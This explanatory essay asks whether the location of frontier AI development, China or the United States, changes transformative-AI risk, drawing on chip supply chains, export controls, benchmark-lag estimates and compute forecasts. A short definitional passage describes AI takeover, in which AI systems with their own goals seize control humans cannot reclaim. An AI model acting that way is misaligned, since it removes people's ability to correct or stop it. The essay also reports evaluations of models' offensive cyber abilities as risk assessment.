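# Whether AI development concentrated in Asia or the West changes the risks from transformative AI

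## What it means for AI to be built in Asia or in the West

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is uncertain when it will arrive and who will build it, but some people who study the dangers of advanced AI think the timing affects who builds it. American companies lead the field now, so one of them will probably build transformative AI if it arrives within a few years. If it takes decades, China has time to catch up. So if the builder's country affects how dangerous the technology is, the arrival date does too.

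That argument links two claims, and either could be false even if the other is true. The wait could be long and America could still keep the lead. Or China could take the lead without changing the danger much, since Chinese and American developers might run the same risks for the same reasons. Someone who accepts both claims still has to say whether a Chinese lead would make things worse or better, and by how much.

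In November 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked members of LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate about AI risk took place, which general considerations should tilt a person towards planning for transformative AI to arrive early or late (*What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, kokotajlod, 2020). The argument about Asia and the West began there as a point about where one person's effort would count. Kokotajlo suggested that the longer the technology takes to arrive, the more likely it is to be built in Asia rather than in the West, where his own influence lay.

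Two years later, *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022) turned this idea into a forecast. The post compares a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can) arrives before 2030 with one in which it arrives later. simeon_c's forecasts for the later world include "China is more likely to lead than pre-2030 (85%)".

The 85% is simeon_c's confidence that a Chinese lead becomes more likely with time, not the probability that China leads. Someone could share that confidence and still think a Chinese lead improbable at any date, and the figure doesn't indicate how much the probability rises. In a separate estimate, simeon_c put the chance that Chinese developers catch up with Western ones by 2035 at about 35%, and catching up is easier than leading. The post also warns that its probabilities have "low resilience", meaning that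 simeon_c expected to revise them.

A more recent version is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note from Forethought, a research group studying the transition to advanced AI. It considers three dates for the full automation of AI research. If this happens by the end of 2027, the note estimates that transformative AI will very likely appear in the United States. If it happens by 2035, the United States is still the probable place, but there is a substantial possibility that China leads. If it happens by 2045, the note gives the two countries about equal chances of leading.

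### The terms of the argument

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, roughly defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He also gave a more detailed definition, which a technology can meet in any of three ways. AI systems might be able to do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that drives such a transition. They might be able to do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transition itself. The definition is looser than AGI because it includes systems that lack many human abilities.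 Under it, a country could also reach transformative AI through surveillance or weapons without having the best general-purpose model.

None of this would let an observer identify the day transformative AI arrived. The full automation of AI research, the event in Forethought's three scenarios, is a more measurable stand-in, because a laboratory either still needs its human researchers or does not. It could also set off an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI and progress speeds up sharply. Forethought distinguishes three loops that could drive one: better software, better chip designs, and more chip production. The loops run at different speeds and depend on location in different ways. A software loop can run inside data centres that a company already has, while a loop that needs new chip factories depends on where people can build and staff them.

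Timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, properly expressed as probabilities spread across many years. Short timelines put it within a few years, and long ones put it decades away. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within twenty years. Commenting on a post by simeon_c, forum member alexrjl complained that people quote the middle of their spread and then argue as though it were a date, even though moving the middle by two years changes the chance of arrival by any given year by only a few percentage points. The complaint is fair and applies to the whole subject, including the question of which country will lead, since hardly anyone has good reason to plan as if America's lead were certain or impossible.

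AI takeover means that AI systems with goals of their own gain control that humans cannot take back. The country that built the systems would lose along with everyone else, so which country it is matters only through how carefully and how hastily its developers work. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. An AI system, a company or a government could hold one, and if people hold it, it matters a great deal which people. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination may require both the ability to destroy and a position that no present or future attack could break.

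### Four meanings of location

Where an AI model was built can mean at least four things: where the data centres that train and run it are located, where the chips and memory in those data centres come from, where the company has its headquarters, or which government can give the company orders it must obey. The answers often differ for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time, though they mostly coincide for a steelworks.

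An American company typically trains its models in an American data centre, under American law, which makes them Western on three of the four meanings. Most of the world's compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the compute added since 2022 is there and about 10% is in China. But the hardware depends heavily on Asia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, while a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Asia supplies 65% of the world's AI-related exports, according to an Allianz Trade study summarised in The Asset's *AI rewires trade Asia tops in related exports US in imports*, and American imports of such goods have tripled since 2023.

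An AI chip passes through several countries before it reaches a data centre. One firm designs the circuits. A foundry prints them on silicon wafers, using machines that only a few firms can make. Other firms supply high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor). A packaging plant then joins the memory and processor into one unit. The table lists the main firms at each step, using data from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) and, for the machines, TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*.

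| Step | Main firms | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Design of leading AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (the only supplier) | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | United States |
| | Tokyo Electron | Japan |
| Processor wafers | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
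| | Micron | United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |

The division of labour is similar across the chip industry as a whole. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) credits the United States with 51% of chip design, 68% of design software and licensed designs, and 47% of manufacturing equipment, but only 10% of wafer fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging. Japan has 26% of equipment and 17% of fabrication. South Korea has 17% of fabrication and 18% of materials. The European Union has 18% of equipment and 8% of fabrication.

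In 2025, memory was a tighter constraint on AI chip production than the leading-edge wafers TSMC makes. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones and ordinary computers need the same wafers, so the AI firms could get more by outbidding other buyers. The four designers used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and by the end of that year memory accounted for about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs. Two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory are Korean.

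### Why "Asia" mostly means China

Under the second meaning of location, AI has been built in Asia all along. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are in Asia, and their leading firms supply the American side. But people who worry that longer timelines would favor Asia have China in mind, not firms such as SK Hynix. "Asia or the West" loosely means "China or the United States", and the rest of the argument is clearer if it names those two countries.

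The trade in high-bandwidth memory shows how firmly these suppliers are tied to the American side. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung, a South Korean company, shipped about 7 million stacks of this memory, worth some $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. A new round of American export controls then effectively closed the Chinese market, and Samsung gave up that business.

The dependence runs both ways. If the factories in Taiwan stopped, American developers would lose their source of new processors. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, but Haver Analytics expects moving production to the United States to take several years. A stoppage would also hurt China. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American economy.

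### Chinese companies abroad

The first and third meanings differ most when a Chinese company trains its models outside China. American rules barred companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced chips. For several years these companies could apparently still rent time on those chips in other countries, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips. By late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The Chinese companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. DeepSeek instead trained in China, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the export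 bans, and worked with Huawei on Chinese replacements.

Outsiders sometimes can't be sure where a company trained its model. In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* repeats the allegation and also cites a report that Moonshot assembled the computing power for its Kimi K3 model from at least two Chinese cloud providers. Chinese cloud providers can own machines in China or lease them abroad, so the two accounts together don't establish which country K3 was trained in. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) says Moonshot did not comment on the allegation at the time. It also reports that the company looked for Nvidia chips to rent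 in Europe, in clusters of 8,000 or more, mainly to serve its users. Such a deal would have meant a Chinese model running in the West, but none of the sources knew of a completed one.

Even basic statistics about where AI is built depend on whether they include computing that companies access remotely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both the chips inside China and those that Chinese companies can use remotely. It estimates a total equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, with wide uncertainty, much of it about the remote portion. The ownership figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* exclude rented offshore computing. Both approaches are reasonable, but they answer different questions, so a comparison of "Chinese" and "American" compute is hard to use unless it states what it counts.

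American export controls used to depend mostly on where chips were shipped, but they now also depend on where the company using them is headquartered. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China or another listed country. The threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries, but exempts chips for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Whether a server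 in Malaysia is lawful can therefore depend on where its user's parent company has its headquarters.

### American companies in the Gulf, and who gives the orders

The Gulf states are advertising energy and capital to attract AI developers, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes, while grid capacity, permits and local opposition slow building in the United States. If an American company runs its best model in the Gulf, the company and the chip designs are still American, but the machines depend on the host country's land and power, and in an emergency the host's police are closer than Washington's. Washington does have control over the supply of hardware, because advanced chips bound for most Middle Eastern countries need an American licence. That requirement survived the policy changes described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but it gives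 Washington less control over chips already delivered than over future shipments. Building in the Gulf also brings local dangers. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide build-out but could slow the expansion of data centres. Chinese companies have also been expanding their access to data centres in the Middle East, so the region doesn't serve only the American side.

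The fourth meaning, command, is the hardest to observe, because a government's power over a company shows only when the two want different things. In one clear case, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that after President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing blocked the imports at the border to protect its own chip industry. It did so even though Chinese developers were short of good chips. US rules reach further, binding Korean memory makers and Malaysian landlords as well as American firms. But taking over a laboratory or directing what its models do goes far beyond restricting trade, and these cases don't show that either government could do it.

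Which meaning matters depends on the risk. The size of a lead depends largely on the computing power a company can use, wherever it is located. Safety practice depends on the company and the law it works under. Who would end up holding power depends mainly on who commands the AI. The location of the chip factories matters most for the risk of war over Taiwan.

### Europe, India and other countries

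The contest for AI leadership is mainly between the United States and China. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which charts Epoch AI data, shows that the two account for nearly all the estimated computing behind frontier models. Europe has ASML, which every maker of leading chips depends on, but few of the largest computing clusters. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* shows only marginal shares for Germany, France and Japan as of May 2025, despite Japan's strength in chipmaking equipment. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 Europe will have about 5% of the world's compute, China 15%, and all other countries outside the United States, including India, 11%.

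simeon_c listed two countries, the United States and the United Kingdom, as home to the laboratories most likely to build AGI before 2030. The United Kingdom's place on the list depended largely on DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but is owned by Google, an American company. DeepMind is therefore American under the ultimate-parent test that the US government now applies to Chinese companies.

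## Where the most advanced AI is built now

American companies make the best AI models, and the best Chinese ones are a few months behind. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measured the gap using an index on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 368 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which an earlier Anthropic model had reached about three months before, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The gap looks larger in computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had reached the level of the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

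Both figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. They don't compare China with the United States. Comparing the countries would usually give a similar result, because the strongest open-weight models are nearly all Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. But Amazon's Ergo is American and open-weight, and it was 175 days behind the closed models when it came out, further than Kimi K3 had been in July. And if a Chinese developer kept its best model closed, a calculation like Raschka's would leave that model out.

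### How a score becomes a number of months

Raschka compares an open-weight model with the first public closed model that scored at least as high on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The lag is the time from the closed model's release to the publication of the open model's weights. Raschka uses a fixed version of the index because the firm keeps changing the tests.

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which dates from about 1 September by Raschka's figures, but the length of its lag depends on the end date used. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on 23 October, 52 days later. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the weights followed in early November, which makes the lag 64 days. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag measured to that date was 93 days.

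Points don't convert into months at a fixed rate either. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on Epoch AI's own index. They compare those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. The same 8 points can match both four months and eight because the best score rises in jumps. If the best closed model improves by 8 points tomorrow, every open model falls 8 points further behind, but its lag in time grows by only a day.

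The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a more elaborate method, borrowed from the statistics of school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI (2026) estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scaled the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and the American model GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI also fitted trend lines through each country's best public models over time, and the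 American line was about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

### Why the estimates disagree

The disagreement is clearest when several people measure the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies a method like Raschka's to the Artificial Analysis index and puts DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind. The benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose give about two months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to American models by ability. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judges that model to be at least four months behind, and more likely six, but does not calculate the gap.

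| Model | Basis of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | about 2 months |
| | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| | CAISI, five subject areas | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| | CAISI, overall | about 6 months |
| | CAISI, cyber only | about 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | Raschka's fixed index | 95 days |
| | Judgement of thezvi | about 6 months |

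Much of the difference depends on whether the developer could have seen the test questions. Questions from public benchmarks leak into training data, and developers can train models on similar ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* split 17 benchmarks into public and private, and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

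GLM-5.2's results follow the same pattern. On a public set of school math competition problems, it scored 98.6%, slightly above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but nearly every recent model scores close to 100%, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. On a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on this test.

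CAISI is part of the US government, which would like American companies to be ahead, and that is a reason to check its work. But it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek's results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test to make sure it was running the model properly. The LessWrong comparison also supports CAISI's finding. American developers may optimise their models for public benchmarks too, and the evidence suggests only that the makers of open models gain more from doing so.

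The gap also depends on the subject tested, though not in a consistent direction. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. Epoch AI put its successor six to seven months behind in cyber, but Epoch and CAISI use different tests, so the change doesn't establish that the gap widened. The British government's AI Security Institute used the same testing programme throughout. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

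Future cyber scores will be harder to interpret because part of the gap between Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and the frontier is deliberate. Moonshot says it removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. It reports that the finished model solves 81% of the problems on a hard security test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version.

Estimates of the gap also change with each release. In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 had beaten every American model in Arena's tests of website design. But it beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself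 published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, as thezvi points out, so the model was roughly what a forecaster should have expected that month.

### Long tasks and unreleased models

In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven of ten. An average score can hide this kind of difference in reliability, and a record of whether each model had ever completed the attack would score all three the same. On a separate test of 41 flaws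 in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for about 20.

This test covered only hacking, and CAISI's last test of a Kimi model's general abilities seems to be the one it ran on Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. On long tasks in general, the gap seems more ordinary. The research group METR measures how long a task, timed by how long it takes a human, a model can complete in half its attempts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fitted trends to those scores and estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. A 50% success rate is low for anyone who wants a model to work unsupervised, and the network attack suggests that the gap might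 be wider at a stricter threshold.

In Mozilla's fit, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so open models, which lag by 4.4 months, manage tasks about 57% as long. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would leave the follower managing tasks a twentieth as long. Comparing leads in months across different periods is therefore misleading. Similarly, thezvi says that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors but that the months had become "denser".

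All these calculations also date models from their public release, but developers can use them for research before then. For the automation of AI research, the models inside the companies matter more than the released ones. If an American company holds a model for four months before release and a Chinese company holds its model for one month, the public comparison understates the American lead by three months. Chinese developers might also have unreleased models, and outsiders can't measure either country's.

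A model that trails the best ones in California can still be dangerous, because the damage it can do depends mostly on its own capabilities. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks on users who had not yet received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### How much of the catching up is copying

Some of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model to imitate the answers that another, usually stronger, model gives to a large number of questions. Those answers reflect the results of experiments that the stronger model's developer paid for. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from an Anthropic model, according to Inc. Russia. American developers aren't sure that copyright law covers distillation, so they mostly complain that it breaks their terms of service,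 according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

It is uncertain how much this explains. thezvi thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, probably Fable, but that this is far from the full explanation. The release dates support the second point. Fable 5 became public in June and K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot can hardly have built the largest open-weight model in the world in those weeks, so any copying from Fable must have happened in the final stages of training. thezvi also thinks that K3's size alone accounts for many of its gains, and that Moonshot won't be able to make a similar jump in size again soon.

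Distillation may also explain K3's poor results on cyberattacks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. The public versions of the best American models have filters that block much of the work on attacks, which could leave a company copying them with few good examples of it. But Moonshot may also have spent less effort on the subject, and nobody outside the company knows how it divided its training.

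If distillation matters a lot, the present gap understates how far behind Chinese developers would be on their own. They could lose months of progress if American companies closed off access to their best models, and a developer that relied entirely on copying could not expect to take the lead. If distillation matters little, Chinese developers can already nearly match the frontier on their own. The available evidence doesn't establish how many months of progress distillation provides. American companies can also benefit from Chinese work, since they can download Kimi's weights, and its licence lets them modify the model and build on it.

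### Compute, money, people and electricity

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. It has added about seven times as much compute as China since 2022, according to the Epoch AI figures given earlier, although that ratio excludes the machines Chinese companies rent abroad. Copying and efficient use of compute help explain why the American lead in models is only a few months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has about 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training, but uses only about 104 billion of them at a time. This design, called a mixture of experts, activates only the parts of the model needed for a query. Chinese developers pursued this efficiency partly because American restrictions left them short of chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

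Developers need chips to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models, so the shortage affects all three. Serving a model as large as Kimi K3 takes many chips, and Mozilla's configuration for it lists at least 64 AI processors. A country could therefore train a model close to the frontier and still have far less capacity to run millions of copies of it. That capacity would matter a great deal if the copies were doing AI research.

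American companies also have far more money. Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and about $9 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index. Chinese government money narrows the difference a little. @IT mentions a state fund of about $8 billion that supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but adding all of it to a single year's private investment would still leave China with less than a fifth of the American total. The American companies are larger too. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and by July 2026 investors valued it at about $65 billion, ten times its valuation six months earlier. They valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to a trillion dollars each.

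Talent is more evenly divided, and which country leads depends on whether one counts researchers by where they come from or where they work. The think tank MacroPolo tracked researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Much of America's research strength therefore consists of people who could, in principle, work elsewhere. These figures are four years old, and the papers predate Moonshot and DeepSeek.

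China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has been adding power stations much faster. This advantage matters less than it might at present, because China lacks the chips to fill data centres. American developers often have the chips but not enough power to run them. Any forecast that reaches into the 2030s needs to account for how long China's chip shortage will last.

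### Who uses the models

Chinese models do better on use than on quality. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, publishes how much text each one processes. The Chinese share of business use there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to a count cited by @IT. Hindustan Times reports that the leading Chinese and American developers were about level in May, and that in June use of the American models rose by two-thirds while use of the Chinese ones tripled.

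Price explains much of this. Across Artificial Analysis's tests, the average task cost $2.75 with Fable, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model. The cheaper models are good enough for much everyday work. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, argues that people still pay for closed models because they keep learning to do new and more valuable tasks before open models do.

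OpenRouter is a skewed sample because its customers tend to shop around. Someone who uses ChatGPT, or a bank that buys directly from Anthropic, doesn't appear in its figures. A large share of tokens can also be a small share of revenue if those tokens are cheap. Closed models took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, though that was before use of Chinese models surged. Chinese developers may not receive all the income from their models, since any cloud company can run an open-weight model and charge less than its developer does. One outside firm sells a small DeepSeek model for $0.18 per million tokens, while DeepSeek charges $0.28.

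American businesses also benefit from Chinese research when they use Chinese models, so wide use of those models does not necessarily mean wide use of AI in China. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its spending on AI after switching to Kimi and GLM, according to its chief executive, and the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler tasks.

China's strength in applying technology is easier to see in its factories. They installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 6% for American factories, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements and don't need a frontier model, so the figures don't show that Chinese industry is ahead in using advanced AI. But they are relevant to which country could use a given model to expand physical production fastest. In an intelligence explosion that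 runs on software alone, the American lead in models and chips matters a great deal and manufacturing speed hardly matters. But if the transition depends on building many chip factories and machines, a country a few months behind in models could still move faster.

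## How a longer wait could move the lead

A longer wait helps China only if its developers gain on the American ones. They could gain through chips, electricity, factories, researchers or ideas. China already has plenty of electricity and factories and a large share of the researchers. It lacks advanced chips, and in the most detailed forecast that shortage lasts until at least 2030. A delay of two or three years would therefore do little to increase China's supply of compute. The supply could grow a great deal over fifteen years, but that is well beyond the forecast's range.

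### Chips

China's effort to make its own AI chips depends mainly on three companies. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, SMIC makes the processors, and CXMT is the main Chinese maker of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power they can produce, based on the supply of memory. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does only about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. The table therefore counts output in H100 equivalents.

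| Year and assumption | Huawei's output (H100 equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, memory from all sources | 880,000 | under 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output |
| 2028, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | about 1 million | about 1% of Nvidia's 2028 output |
| 2028, with a very large flow of smuggled memory | about 11 million | about 11% of Nvidia's 2028 output |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

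The 2030 comparison favors Huawei because it uses Nvidia's output from two years earlier. The smuggling case also favors Huawei, because it assumes that the company smuggles in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Epoch AI considers that implausible.

Huawei's share falls between 2026 and 2028 because many of its recent chips contain foreign memory. Chinese firms stockpiled that memory before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. The 2028 figure also leaves out chips that use slower, cheaper memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. So the drop doesn't mean Chinese factories are producing less.

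Chinese memory production is growing very fast. CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate relies on a projection that it will use 100,000 a month by 2028. Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an advantage in total compute of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. By 2028, weak processors would hold Huawei back almost as much as scarce memory.

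The processors are weak partly because of lithography, the step in which a machine prints circuit patterns with light. Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet machines, which print finer patterns because they use a shorter wavelength, out of China. SMIC uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower, more expensive and riskier. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that makes Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made replacements for the extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, projects that the best American chips will be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's best by 2027, up from about five times. Epoch AI's figure for 2027 is almost the same.

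Yield, the share of chips that work, is another difficulty. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the chance that a chip has none shrinks exponentially with its area:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²).

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137 mm² phone processors work, but only 12% of 800 mm² AI processors would work at the same defect rate. This probably explains why Huawei shrank each of the two processor dies in its AI chips from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm². At the example's defect rate, the smaller dies would raise the yield from about 18% to 35% but leave less room for circuits on each chip. Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

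SMIC's factories do seem large enough to make millions of Ascend dies, which would take at most 20,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

Huawei's plan for the 2030s is to stack layers of circuits so that more transistors fit above the same area, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is trying this first on phone chips, which are small and run cool. The first folded AI chip should arrive in 2030, and by 2031 Huawei wants to match the transistor density of a far more advanced process. The plan suits China's strengths, because Chinese firms have decades of experience in packaging chips and can still import most of the machines that bond layers together. But a stack fails if either layer is faulty, so stacking makes poor yields worse. Nvidia also expects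 to ship stacked chips in 2028, with finer circuits.

This forecast could be wrong in either direction. China could get extreme ultraviolet machines sooner than expected, or LogicFolding could work better. New algorithms could reduce the need for fast memory, although that would help Nvidia too. But Huawei could also lose access to the foreign equipment it still buys, or have to share Chinese memory with more rivals. Export controls may also have made China more determined to produce its own chips, which would make the controls' long-run effect harder to predict.

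### Electricity and construction

China doesn't yet have enough chips to use much of its electricity advantage for AI. If each of Huawei's 1.5 million chips needed 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, together they would draw 3 gigawatts. Chinese power stations produce more than 1,000 gigawatts on average. Even the chips in the optimistic forecast for 2030 would need only about 24 to 36 gigawatts, at 2 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. China has recently added several hundred gigawatts of generating capacity a year, though much of it is solar and wind power that runs only part of the time.

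A shortage of electricity in the US could also narrow the gap. But even if it left half of Nvidia's 2026 output idle, the other half would still provide about 13 times as much compute as all of Huawei's. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as its previous generation, so a company that replaces its old chips can add a lot of compute without a new grid connection. American companies can also build data centers abroad, as some are doing in the Gulf.

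Electricity would matter much more in the 2030s if Chinese chips became plentiful while American grids stayed congested. China could then fill new data centres with chips as quickly as it built them, so the speed of its construction industry would directly increase its compute.

### Software first, factories later

The most interesting argument for a long-run Chinese advantage is that a later intelligence explosion would depend more on chip production. Forethought expects people to automate the fastest of the three loops described earlier first, so an early explosion would run mainly on software. A round of software improvement might take days or weeks, while a new chip design has to wait for a factory to make it, and a new factory takes years to build.

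The length of the wait would be evidence about which loop matters. If AI still can't do all AI research in 2045, one likely reason is that software improvements were hard to find and each step needed far more compute. Further progress would then depend on making enormous numbers of chips, and Forethought thinks China may be able to expand industrial production faster than the United States. If AI can do all AI research by 2027, new factories will come too late to matter.

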